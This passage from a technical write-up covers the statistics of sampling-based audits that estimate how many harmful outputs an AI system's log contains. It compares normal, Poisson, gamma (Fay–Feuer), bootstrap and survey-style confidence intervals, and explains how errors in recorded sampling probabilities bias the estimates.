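The expected number of harmful outputs found (36) and the effective event count (2.8) differ because they average the sampling probabilities of the 2,000 harmful outputs in different ways. The expected number is 2,000 times the ordinary average, which is 1/55. The effective event count is 2,000 times the harmonic mean, which is one divided by the average weight, or about 1/721. A few very small probabilities barely affect the ordinary average but sharply lower the harmonic mean. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) makes a similar point about simulations of rare events, where rare and very large weights dominate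 measures based on squared weights.

Even the effective event count describes only the spread of the estimates and says nothing about their shape. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and a normal curve has a skewness of zero. For the weighted estimate it is

Σ y(1 − π)(1 − 2π)/π² / V^(3/2) ≈ 4.2.

With equal weights, skewness is about one divided by the square root of the expected number found. A uniform sample would have a skewness of 4.2 if the auditor expected to find 0.06 harmful outputs. The uniform audit with 20,000 labels has a skewness of 1.6. The square-root rule makes the estimate much more precise than uniform sampling does, but also further from normal.

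The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the gap between the actual distribution and the normal curve for any sample size. Here the bound is about 0.56 times 4.2, or 2.3. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound does not help us judge how accurate the normal approximation is.

To see what this does to the interval, it helps to divide the audits according to what they find in bands B and C.

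| Harmful outputs found | Share of audits | Typical interval | Contains 2,000 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| None in B or C | 17% | 810 to 1,590 | 5% of the time |
| One in B, none in C | 29% | 760 to 2,320 | 92% of the time |
| Two or more in B, none in C | 50% | 860 to 2,910 (for two) | almost always |
| At least one in C | 3% | below 0 to 19,500 (for one) | almost always |

Overall, about 82% of the intervals contain the true total. Nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low, so an auditor who relies on this interval is much more likely to understate the harm than to overstate it.

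Coverage close to 95% does not prove that the distribution is normal. An auditor who knew the true standard error would get better coverage, since the estimate plus or minus 2,350 would contain the true value in about 97% of audits. But this interval would usually extend below zero, and it would miss in every audit that found a harmful output in band C. Similarly, an interval based on the true standard deviation of Chen's exponential curve contains the true value 94.8% of the time, and every miss is on the same side.

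More labels do not necessarily improve coverage. Under the square-root rule, an auditor needs about 690,000 labels for a relative standard error of 10%, which is an effective event count of 100. But the auditor would expect only 1.15 harmful outputs from band C, and 32% of audits would find none there. In those audits the estimate averages 1,800 with an estimated standard error of about 74, so the interval usually ends below 2,000. Coverage is about 76%, which is worse than with 20,000 labels, because the band B estimate is now so precise that the interval is too narrow to cover the harm missed in band C.

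Under the same rule, the auditor would need about 5.8 million labels to expect ten harmful outputs from band C. A probability floor cannot make the largest weight small either, because even if the auditor used all 20,000 labels on band C, each output sampled there would have a weight of 4,950.

### Why the estimated standard error gives no warning

As in the worked sample, harmful outputs that the auditor misses add nothing to the estimated variance. An audit that misses the outputs with the largest weights therefore produces a low estimate with a small standard error and a narrow interval.

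The next table changes only the number of harmful outputs in band C.

| Harmful outputs in band C | True total | True standard error | Median estimated standard error | Intervals containing the true total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,800 | 496 | 520 | 86% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 520 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 3,800 | 3,490 | 530 | 35% |

The true standard error rises sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the median estimate barely changes. In all three cases, a typical sample contains thousands of outputs from band C, all of them harmless.

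The effective event count is equally misleading when the auditor calculates it from the sample. It is about 36 in a typical audit that finds harm only in band A, although 95% of the intervals from such audits miss the true total. It is 11.5 in the sample worked by hand. In an audit that finds one harmful output in band C, it drops to about 1.7, which is closer to the true value of 2.8. The bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the labeled outputs, fails for the same reason. If every labeled output from band C is harmless, every resample will also show no harm in that band.

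A better check uses the weights of all sampled outputs, including the harmless ones. The auditor knows these weights even if the sample contains no harmful outputs. In the worked sample, the largest weight was 11 times the estimated standard error. This check can raise a false alarm, because the low-scoring part of the log may contain no harmful outputs. But the auditor cannot rule them out from the sample, and so needs an interval that accounts for how many labels came from that part of the log.

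### This log and future traffic

So far the target has been the number of harmful outputs in one stored log, and all the uncertainty has come from sampling that log. A developer may instead want to know the underlying rate at which the system produces harmful outputs, and this log is just one result of that rate. *Functional central limit theorems for single-stage samplings designs* (2015) proves separate theorems for these two targets.

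Suppose each output is harmful independently with its own probability p. The variance for the underlying rate, expressed as a number of outputs in a log of this size, is then

Σ p(1 − π)/π + Σ p(1 − p).

In the example, sampling contributes about 1,440,600 to the variance, and chance variation in the log itself adds only about 1,900. This raises the standard error from 1,200 to 1,201.

Wang proves the general rule for logistic regression in the 2018 paper on subsampling. If the sample is a vanishing share of the data, the estimate has the same limiting distribution whether the target is the data itself or the process behind it. If the share stays substantial, the variance is larger when the target is the process. Skalnes and Oberst likewise add the variance from sampling to the variance from the data, after multiplying the latter by n/N, which is 1/5,000 here.

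The difference is noticeable in much larger audits. A standard error of 100 for the log's harmful total requires roughly 2.5 million labels, and the standard error for the underlying rate would then be about 109. If the labels were right, an auditor who labeled the entire log would know its harmful total exactly, but the standard error for the underlying rate would still be 44 outputs, or 2.2%.

These figures assume that harmful outputs occur independently, but one user or conversation can produce many of them. Suppose the 2,000 harmful outputs come from 400 conversations with five each, and the number of such conversations varies by chance from one log to the next. The variance from the log is then 400 × 5² = 10,000, which gives a standard error of 100, or 5%, even after a complete review. The formulas for the total in this log do not change, because they treat the labels as fixed and the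 only randomness comes from the auditor's independent draws.

Neither calculation accounts for changes in the system or its users. A new model, a different mix of requests or a newly popular way around the safeguards can change p itself. Labeling more of the old log doesn't measure that change, so an auditor who wants next month's rate has to sample outputs from that month.

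## Intervals when few or no harmful outputs are found

If an audit finds no harmful outputs, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the normal interval shrinks to a single point. The result is still some evidence that the log does not contain very many harmful outputs, because if it did, the sample would probably have included at least one.

### The limit after finding nothing

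Suppose the log contains Y harmful outputs. The draws are independent, so the chance of missing all of them is the product of their values of 1 − π. Let π_min be the smallest sampling probability in the log. Each factor is at most 1 − π_min, so

P(none found) ≤ (1 − π_min)^Y ≤ e^(−π_min Y).

This chance drops below 5% once Y exceeds ln 20 / π_min. Since ln 20 is 2.996, the 95% upper limit on the number of harmful outputs is

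3.0 / π_min = 3.0 w_M,

where w_M is the largest weight of any output in the log. If the log contained more harmful outputs than this, at least 95% of samples would include one. The argument doesn't use the normal curve or assume anything about where the harmful outputs are.

Under uniform sampling, π_min is n/N, and dividing the limit by N gives a rate of 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%. Drug regulators also use the rule, for whole trials and for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, as a result, a side effect nobody has observed can be listed as more frequent than it really is.

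The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 harmless answers are enough to reject a harm rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error. Rejecting the example log's rate of 2 per 100,000 at the same risk of error takes about 150,000 harmless answers.

Most weighted audits of the example log find dozens of harmful outputs in band A but none in band C. The limit then applies to band C alone:

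| Sampling design, 20,000 labels | Weight in band C | Limit for band C if none found | Relative standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform | 5,000 | 15,000 | 158% |
| Square root | 5,975 | 17,900 | 60% |
| Proportional to risk | 49,500 | 148,000 | 158% |

Under uniform sampling, the limit of 15,000 also applies to the whole log if the sample contains no harmful outputs. The square-root rule cuts the standard error by more than half but raises the limit on band C, because it moves labels away from that band. With 20,000 labels, no choice of sampling probabilities gives a tight limit on band C. Even if the auditor used every label there and found no harmful outputs, the limit would be 14,800, which is 74 times the true number. To reach a limit of 2,000, the auditor would have to label about 148,000 outputs from the band and find none harmful.

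*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a similar result in engineering, which limits the failure probability of a system with many components when none failed in testing. The limit depends on the least-tested set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, and extra tests of other components don't improve it.

Giving every output a minimum probability of being sampled caps the upper limit before sampling begins. If a share α of the sample is drawn uniformly, no weight exceeds N/(αn), so the limit is at most 3N/(αn). For the example log, this maximum is 30,000 when α is 0.5 and 150,000 when α is 0.1.

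The upper limit marks which numbers the sample can rule out, and numbers below it may remain almost equally plausible. Kaur measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, the chance of a result under a high harm rate divided by its chance under a low one. For 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the ratio between rates of 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.77, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. For band C, the same calculation compares totals of 2,000 and 200 harmful outputs. A sample drawn under the square-root rule would miss all of them with probability 0.72 if there were 2,000 and 0.97 if there were 200, a ratio of 0.74. Finding exactly one would have multiplied the odds of 2,000 against 200 by 7.4.

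Audits that cover many kinds of harm need a higher limit for each kind. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses the case where many possible failures are all absent from the sample. A simple solution is to divide the 5% risk of error among the kinds of harm. With 20 kinds, each gets 0.25%, and the multiplier rises from 3.0 to ln 400 ≈ 6.0. If none of the 20 turned up in band C, the limit for each would be about 35,800.

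### Exact limits when the weights are equal

When sampling probabilities are small, the number of harmful outputs found in a band almost follows a Poisson distribution with mean πY, where Y is the band's harmful total. This distribution describes counts of rare, independent events. If every output has the same weight, the counts from all bands add up to a single Poisson count, for which exact 95% limits exist. Write χ²(q; d) for the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. After finding x harmful outputs, the limits on the expected number are

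lower = ½χ²(0.025; 2x),  upper = ½χ²(0.975; 2x + 2),

with a lower limit of zero when x = 0.

| Harmful outputs found | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.2 | 42.8 |

Multiplying these by the weight gives limits on the total number of harmful outputs. When no harmful outputs are found, the multiplier is 3.7 rather than 3.0 because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

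If a uniform audit of the example log finds one harmful output, the interval runs from 127 to 27,900. That is very wide, but intervals built this way contain the true total in 99% of uniform audits, compared with 33% for the normal interval.

### The gamma interval for unequal weights

With unequal weights, the estimate is a weighted sum of Poisson counts. Health statisticians have studied such sums for decades because age-standardised death rates have the same form. To compare two counties with different age profiles, they average each county's death rates across age groups, weighting each group by its share of a standard population. If a county has few residents in some age group, each death in that group gets a large weight, just as a harmful output does in a thinly sampled band.

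Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022) explain in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* that no exact interval is available for such a sum. The most cautious of the common approximations is the gamma interval of Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*. It is based on an exact relationship between Poisson counts and the gamma distribution. At least x Poisson events have happened by a given time if the xth has arrived, and the waiting time for the xth has a gamma distribution. Fay and Feuer assume that a similar relationship roughly holds for a weighted sum, and use a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the estimate.

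If v is the estimated variance of Ŷ, the lower limit is

(v / 2Ŷ) χ²(0.025; 2Ŷ²/v).

The upper limit has to allow for one more event than the sample contained. In an ordinary count this adds one, but here the extra event could have any of the weights, so the method assumes the largest. Let Y⁺ = Ŷ + w_M and v⁺ = v + w_M². The upper limit is

(v⁺ / 2Y⁺) χ²(0.975; 2(Y⁺)²/v⁺).

The auditor must take w_M from the whole log, even if none of the harmful outputs found has that weight. When all weights are equal, the formulas reduce to the exact Poisson limits.

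Fay and Feuer illustrate the method with records of Down's syndrome among births in Michigan from 1950 to 1964. Among children born fifth or later in their family, 740 had the condition. None of them was among the 327 births to mothers under 20, but that group's weight was more than 30 times that of any other group. The age-adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000, and a single case in the youngest group would have raised it to 110.2. The formulas above give an interval from 67.7 to 188.3, which matches the published figures. Two competing methods put the upper limit at about 84.

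The youngest mothers correspond to band C in the example log. A typical audit of that log under the square-root rule finds no harmful outputs in band C and gives an estimate of about 1,800, with an estimated variance of about 246,000. The largest weight is 5,975.

| | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total used | 1,800 | 7,775 |
| Variance used | 246,000 | 35.9 million |
| Degrees of freedom | 26.3 | 3.36 |
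| Chi-squared value | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Limit on harmful outputs | 960 | 23,000 |

The normal formula gives 830 to 2,770. The two lower limits are close, but the gamma interval's upper limit is more than eight times as high. That upper limit is only slightly above the 22,000 that the gamma formula gives when the sample contains no harmful outputs, because both limits depend mainly on the largest weight.

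For the example log, the gamma interval contains the true total in more than 99% of audits, compared with 82% for the normal interval. If band C contained 2,000 harmful outputs instead of 200, the figures would be about 99% for the gamma interval and about 35% for the normal interval.

Reporting the bands separately makes such a wide interval easier to interpret. For bands A and B together, the largest weight is 343 and the gamma interval runs from 960 to about 3,500. For band C, the interval runs from 0 to 22,000. The separate intervals show that the audit has measured the harm among high-scored and middle-scored outputs moderately well and that band C makes the overall upper limit high. Both intervals would have to be somewhat wider to hold jointly with 95% confidence.

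The R function *ageadjust.direct*, by Fay and Aragon, computes the gamma interval. For each band, an auditor can enter the number of harmful outputs found as deaths, the number of labels as the local population and the band's size as the standard population. The auditor must include bands where no harmful outputs were found, or the function will use too small a value for the largest weight.

### Comparing the intervals on sparse data

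Several methods are meant to narrow the gamma interval. Tiwari, Clegg and Zou spread the extra event evenly over all the groups instead of assuming it has the largest weight (*Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates*, 2006). The Fay–Kim method averages the two gamma distributions used for the lower and upper limits. The Anderson–Rosenberg method puts the effective event count, Ŷ²/v, into the exact Poisson formulas. An older method by Dobson and colleagues shifts and rescales the exact limits for the raw count. The next table shows the results of applying each method to the typical audit.

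| Method | 95% interval for the harmful total |
|---|---:|
| Normal | 830 to 2,770 |
| Dobson | 910 to 2,940 |
| Anderson–Rosenberg | 960 to 3,070 |
| Tiwari | 960 to 13,000 |
| Fay–Kim | 880 to 19,500 |
| Fay–Feuer | 960 to 23,000 |

The methods of Dobson and of Anderson and Rosenberg correct the shape of the interval, but they ignore the largest weight unless the sample contains a harmful output with that weight. The upper limit from Tiwari's method depends on how the auditor divides the log. Without labeling any more outputs, the auditor could reduce the limit from 13,000 to about 7,000 by splitting band A into ten identical parts, which would lower the average weight per band.

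Fay and Feuer tested their gamma interval on 500 simulated populations with an average of ten events each. As the weights became more variable, Dobson's upper limit and the approximate bootstrap limit fell below the true rate too often, while the gamma limit became more conservative. In a simulation based on the Michigan births, Dobson's limit was too low in 20% of runs, the bootstrap limit in 16% and the gamma limit in none, against a target of 2.5%.

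Morris, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of stability of directly standardized rates for sparse data*, judge Dobson's method more favourably. They simulated 19 age groups with between 1 and 100 expected events. The normal interval contained the true rate in only 87% to 90% of simulations with five expected events and 91% to 93% with ten, and they consider it unsuitable below 100. Dobson's and Tiwari's intervals were both accurate with ten or more events, so they advise against publishing a rate based on fewer than ten.

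A harm audit can't rely on that threshold. The typical audit of the example log finds about 36 harmful outputs, but the weight in band C is 172 times the weight in band A. Talih and colleagues show how much such differences in weight affect intervals. They used death records from 3,147 US counties as the truth, simulated each county 10,000 times, and checked whether each method's intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. They grouped the counties by number of deaths and by the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

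When this coefficient was 0.5 or less, nearly all the methods did well. The results below are for deaths from all causes in counties with 10 to 19 deaths and a coefficient above 0.5. They cover four racial and ethnic groups and leave out a fifth group, which had only two such counties.

| Method | Counties where coverage reached 95% |
|---|---:|
| Anderson–Rosenberg | 64% to 78% |
| Tiwari | 75% to 81% |
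| Fay–Kim | 100% |
| Fay–Feuer | 100% |

The coefficient for the example log's three bands is about 1.3. Talih and colleagues suggest the Fay–Kim interval for highly variable weights because it is narrower, and the Fay–Feuer interval when their variability is unknown. The Fay–Feuer interval has reached 95% coverage in almost every simulation, though nobody has proved that it always does. An auditor making a safety claim has good reason to accept the Fay–Feuer interval's extra width.

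### What the bootstrap can and cannot add

To get a bootstrap interval, the auditor repeatedly resamples the labeled outputs, recalculates the estimate each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. This captures the lopsided shape that the normal formula misses. For the earlier sample, with 28 harmful outputs in band A and two in band B, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 900 to 3,000, compared with 770 to 2,870 from the normal formula.

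But resampling cannot account for harmful outputs in band C that the sample missed, and if an audit found no harmful outputs, both ends of the interval would be zero.

The bootstrap is more useful when the sample contains many violations with very different weights. Dobi and colleagues report normal intervals at Pinterest and also bootstrap each day's draws. They flag estimates that depend on a few violations with large weights, and policy experts review those items if the estimate triggers an alert. The review catches a high estimate caused by one mistaken label, but not a low estimate caused by a violation missing from the sample.

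### Smoothing and prior assumptions

Jeffreys smoothing, which OpenAI used in its deployment simulation, adds half an event to the count of harmful outputs so that the estimate is not zero when none are found. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing which rates were plausible beforehand. The Jeffreys prior is meant to add as little information as possible.

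After a uniform sample with no harmful outputs, this prior gives an estimate of 2,500 harmful outputs in the example log, with a 95% upper limit of 9,600. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an upper limit of 15,000, over 50% higher, although both priors are meant to be neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that neutral priors can give conflicting results when no events have been observed.

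Unequal weights make the problem worse. Adding half a harmful output to band C raises the estimate by 2,988, which is more than the true total for the whole log. If the auditor divided band C into ten parts and added half an output to each, the estimate would rise by about 29,900. The auditor safely added half an output when setting sampling probabilities for band B after the pilot, because a poor guess there only makes the estimate less precise, whereas adding it to the final estimate counts harm that the auditor never observed.

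Winkler and colleagues recommend instead using a prior based on real information, such as earlier audits of similar logs. This can narrow the interval considerably, but the sample contains so little evidence about band C that the estimate for that band would depend mostly on the prior. An auditor who uses such a prior should also publish the result calculated without it.

Winkler and colleagues also caution against treating upper limits as estimates in later calculations. If neither of two models' samples contained a harmful output and a developer ranked the models by their upper limits, the model with more labels would look safer even if the two were equally harmful.

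### Intervals from survey statistics

Survey statisticians face a related problem when they estimate small percentages from samples with unequal weights. In *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) note that the American Community Survey, the largest US household survey, uses the normal interval. For small proportions, this interval can extend below zero, and it often contains the true value much less frequently than its stated confidence level.

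The usual remedy is to convert the sample into an equivalent uniform one. Franco et al. (2014) define the effective sample size as the number of uniformly sampled units that would give the same precision. If p̂ is the estimated rate, this is approximately

n* = p̂(1 − p̂) / estimated variance of p̂.

The auditor then uses n* as the sample size and p̂n* as the number of events in an interval designed for uniform samples. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) proposes modifying the exact binomial interval in this way. *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data* (Kott, Andersson and Nerman, 2001) discusses a similar adaptation of the Wilson interval, which it describes as ad hoc. The Wilson interval is asymmetric and works well for simple random samples.

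For the typical audit, n* is about 732,000, although the auditor bought only 20,000 labels. With the true variance, n* would be about 139,000. The formula overstates the precision because the estimated variance includes no contribution from band C. At small rates, p̂n* is the effective event count, which is 13.2 here, so the exact version gives the Anderson–Rosenberg interval of 960 to 3,070. Intervals computed this way contain the true total in about 84% of audits of the example log, barely more often than normal intervals do.

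Accurate coverage is harder to achieve with one-sided limits than with two-sided intervals. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes this to skewness. In an audit of harm, an upper limit below the true rate is usually a more serious error than a lower limit above it.

Another survey method avoids the problem by calculating an exact interval for each band before combining them. *A Comprehensive Dataset of Factory Farms in California* uses it for images in which the facilities are very rare, with none at all in many of the groups sampled. The method adds up the bands' upper limits, weighted by band size, and then shrinks the distance from the estimate, because the errors are unlikely to be at their worst in every band at once. For bands with shares w of the log and n labels each, the shrinking factor is

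R = √(Σ w²/n) / Σ (w/√n).

*Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares five ways of combining bands and finds that exact intervals with such a factor have the best coverage. Suppose an audit of the example log finds 35 harmful outputs in band A, two in band B and none in band C. R is 0.98, because band C dominates both sums, and the interval runs from about 950 to 25,600. This is close to the gamma interval, since both methods allow for harmful outputs in a band where the sample contained none.

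### Pooling several weeks

An auditor who samples a new log every week can combine the results. Suppose four weekly logs are each like the example log, the auditor labels 20,000 outputs from each under the same design, and none of the samples contains a harmful output from band C. The limit of 17,900 then applies to the band's total over all four logs, which averages about 4,500 per week. The limit holds even if the rate varies between weeks, so as many as 17,900 could have occurred in a single week.

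Pooling weekly audits reduces the limit slowly. If each log had 200 harmful outputs in band C, it would take about 90 audits for the chance of finding none to fall to 5%.

Dobi and colleagues average seven daily estimates to detect changes from one week to the next. If the daily errors are independent, the variance falls to a seventh. If estimates ℓ days apart have correlation ρ_ℓ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

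1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7) ρ_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1 to 6.

A correlation of 0.1 at every distance raises the variance by 60%. Fresh random draws have independent sampling errors, so the correlation comes from other sources, such as changes in the content or in the model that supplies the labels. The correlation affects conclusions about a trend but not the sampling limit on the total in the pooled logs.

### Choosing an interval

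Three numbers determine which interval to use: the count of harmful outputs found, the largest weight in the log, and the effective event count.

| Result of the audit | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| No harmful outputs found | 0 to 3.7 w_M |
| Some found, all weights equal | exact Poisson limits times the weight |
| Some found, unequal weights | Fay–Feuer gamma interval |
| Effective event count of at least 100, and w_M at most a tenth of the estimated standard error | normal interval is also acceptable |

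The threshold of 100 follows the advice of Morris and colleagues on the normal interval. The second condition is based on the case of 100 harmful outputs with equal weights, where each weight is a tenth of the standard error. An auditor who decided before the audit to report only an upper limit, and who finds no harmful outputs, can use 3.0 instead of 3.7. Switching to 3.0 only because the sample contained no harmful outputs can raise the risk of error above 5%.

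The second condition matters most in large audits, such as the earlier one with 690,000 labels. If that audit finds no harmful outputs in band C, the effective event count is nearly 600, far above the threshold. However, the largest weight is 173, more than twice the estimated standard error of 74. The normal interval runs from about 1,655 to 1,945 and does not contain the true total, while the gamma interval runs from about 1,660 to 2,360.

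## Errors in the recorded sampling probabilities

Every estimate, standard error and limit so far relies on the sampling probability that the program stored for each output. If an output's actual chance of entering the sample was different, its weight is wrong, and labeling more outputs does not correct the error.

### The bias identity

Let π be an output's true sampling probability and q the one in the record. The auditor weights by 1/q, but the program still selects the output with probability π. With this change, the earlier proof that the estimate is unbiased gives

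E(Ŷ/N) = (1/N) Σ E(I)·y/q = (1/N) Σ y·π/q.

A harmful output that was sampled with probability π but recorded with probability q counts, on average, as π/q outputs. Recording too high a probability therefore makes the estimate too low, and vice versa. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) derives the same result for ratings in recommender systems. Its formula contains 1 − π/q because it defines bias as the truth minus the expected estimate.

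Suppose the recorded sampling probability for band A is 1/35, as under the square-root rule, but a bug made the program use 1/70. The band's 1,200 harmful outputs then count as 600 on average, and the expected estimate for the whole log falls from 2,000 to 1,400.

Random errors in the recorded probabilities do not cancel out. If half of them are twice the true value and the rest are half the true value, the average of π/q is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so the estimate is 25% too high.

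Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) warn in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* that the same absolute error matters more when the probability is small. Recording a probability 0.0001 too low raises the weight by about 0.3% in band A, but to about 2.5 times its correct value in band C.

The Hájek estimate cancels an error that multiplies every probability by the same factor, but not an error in band A alone, because that band contributes only 0.02% of the sum of the weights.

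### A wrong screening score costs only precision

A bad screening score causes no bias as long as the program stores the sampling probabilities it actually used. Dobi and colleagues confirmed this in the simulation where they made the scores progressively worse while keeping the labels and view counts fixed.

| Quality of scores | Average error of the estimate | Width of the interval | Violations in the sample |
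|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderately worse | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
| Much worse | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The average error stayed below 0.3%, within the simulation's random noise. Restoring the original precision would take about 1.6 times as many labels with the moderately worse scores and 2.7 times as many with the much worse ones.

Suppose an outdated score in the example log puts 100 of band A's harmful outputs in band C and 100 of band C's harmless outputs in band A. If each band keeps the same sampling probability, the relative standard error rises from 60% to 71%, but the estimate still averages 2,000.

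### How the record becomes wrong

The table lists common errors and their usual effect. Most of them make the system look safer than it is.

| What happens | True probability | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An output is outside the sampling frame | zero | too low |
| The program skips outputs without a score | zero | too low |
| A score rises after the draw, and the record uses the new one | below the record | too low |
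| A score falls after the draw, and the record uses the new one | above the record | too high |
| The record contains a probability above one | below the record | too low |
| The program removes duplicates before the draw | zero for the removed copies | too low |
| The system logs one output twice | about twice the record | too high |
| The program draws whole conversations | equal to the record | no bias, but the usual standard error is too small |
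| A selected output gets no label and counts as harmless | below the record, in effect | too low |

### Outputs outside the sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list of outputs that the program could have selected. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the frame covered only part of the company's traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Their pipeline also could not handle conversations with file attachments. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

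Excluded traffic can have a different rate of harmful outputs. For example, a model can misreport the contents of an attached file only in a conversation that has one. The sampling frame can also change between audits, because privacy updates may alter which data are available, as Williams and colleagues note.

Suppose the frame omits 10 million of the example log's outputs, including 500 of its 2,000 harmful ones. The estimated total is then 1,500 on average. Dividing by N gives 1.5 per 100,000, and dividing by the size of the frame gives 1.67. The second figure is correct for the frame, but both are below the log's rate of 2. If the omitted outputs had been harmful less often than the rest, dividing by the size of the frame would have given too high a rate for the log.

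Records that are deleted or lost before the sample is drawn are also outside the frame. If a developer keeps outputs for 30 days and the auditor samples at the end of a quarter, about two thirds of the quarter's outputs have no chance of selection.

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had zero probability of selection, because they never appear in the sample. The samples would look the same whether all 10 million excluded outputs were harmful or none were, so the log's overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to about 10,000 per 100,000. Giving more weight to similar outputs inside the frame assumes, without evidence from the samples, that the excluded outputs are equally safe.

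Unlike a probability of zero, a very small sampling probability still gives a finite upper limit when the sample contains no harmful outputs. The probability floor guarantees such a limit for outputs in the sampling frame, but not for outputs that never reach the sampling program.

### Missing and changing scores

A program that skips outputs without a screening score gives them a sampling probability of zero. A substitute score like Pinterest's keeps them in the frame and causes no bias, but it can make the estimate much less precise when most of the log is low-risk. The example log's median score falls in band C, so if scoring failed for 60 of band A's harmful outputs, the program would sample them at 1/5,975 instead of 1/35, and the relative standard error would rise from 60% to 67%. Putting unscored outputs in a band of their own, with a higher sampling probability, reduces this loss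 of precision.

Scores that change after the draw are more dangerous. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier after the program has drawn the sample, and the auditor looks up each output's probability using the new scores. If the new classifier moves 100 harmful outputs from band C to band A, each had a 1/5,975 chance of being sampled, but the auditor uses 1/35. These outputs then add almost nothing to the estimate, and the expected total falls from 2,000 to about 1,900. If the new classifier instead moves 100 harmful outputs from band A to band C, each counts as 172 on average, and the expected total rises to about 19,100.

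In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe similar failures they saw while building a Microsoft service that chooses news stories and other content for websites. Some systems stored a reference to a database entry instead of the value used in the decision, and a separate process later updated the entry. In other cases, an editor overrode the service's choice and the log kept the editor's choice next to the probability of the original one. They solve this by recording the inputs, the choice and its probability together at the moment of the decision.

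Joining the labels to the probabilities can also introduce errors. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) studies weighted estimates of treatment effects from linked data sets and finds that even a small share of wrong links can cause substantial bias. In the example, if 1% of the labels are attached to another sampled output at random, the expected total nearly doubles to 3,800. This is because in about a quarter of audits, a harmful label from band A is attached to an output from band C, which adds almost 6,000 to the estimate. With uniform sampling, the same mistake would leave the estimate unchanged because all the weights are equal.

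### Rounding, caps and approximations

Rounding matters most for small probabilities. Under the square-root rule, band C's probability is 0.000167. Rounding it to four decimal places gives 0.0002, so each harmful output in the band counts as 0.84 of an output. Rounding it to three places gives zero, which leaves the weight undefined.

Recorded sampling probabilities must also be capped at one. In the large audit for a 5% relative error, the square-root rule gives band A an uncapped value of about 3.7. Recording 3.7 instead of one would reduce the estimate of the band's 1,200 harmful outputs to about 320.

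Some analysts deliberately cap large weights by replacing very small probabilities with a minimum when they compute the estimate. Li and colleagues, writing about search engines, note that this adds a small bias but can greatly reduce the variance. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) derives the bias from such a cap with the same identity that gives the bias from wrong probabilities. Unlike a probability floor, which changes how often the program selects an output, a cap changes only the weight.

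In the example log, capping the weights at 1,000 lowers the expected estimate to about 1,830 but cuts the typical error, including bias, from 60% to 28% of the true total. Ignoring band C completely would cut it slightly further, to 27%. Both methods work well only because band C contains few harmful outputs. If it contained 2,000, the capped estimate would average about 2,130 against a true total of 3,800. An auditor who caps the weights is in effect assuming that the least-sampled part of the log contains few harmful outputs.

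Fixed-size samples often come with approximate probabilities, such as Pinterest's 1 − e^(−wτ) for an item with priority w and a stored threshold τ. An auditor might record wτ instead, because the two are almost equal when wτ is small. They differ by only 1.5% when wτ is 0.03. But when wτ is 1, the recorded probability is 1 and the actual probability is about 0.63, so the item counts as 0.63 on average instead of 1. High-priority items are the most likely to be violations, so using wτ makes the estimate too low.

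### Duplicates and whole conversations

If the program removes duplicate outputs before the draw to avoid repeated reviews, a harmful reply that 50 users received counts only once. The auditor can correct this by storing the number of copies of each output and multiplying its label by that number.

Removing copies after the draw causes a similar problem when the sampling probability is high. Suppose band A contains 100 identical harmful replies, and the auditor keeps only one of those selected, with a weight of 35. The sample contains at least one copy about 95% of the time, so the group counts as about 33 outputs on average instead of 100. The auditor can still avoid repeated review by labeling the text once and applying that label to every selected copy.

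Many auditors prefer to draw whole conversations, because reviewers need the context anyway. If the program selects a conversation with probability π and the auditor labels every reply in it, each reply also has probability π and the estimate is unbiased. However, the replies enter the sample together, so the draws are no longer independent. Let t be the number of harmful replies in a conversation. The variance is then

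Σ t²(1 − π)/π over all conversations,

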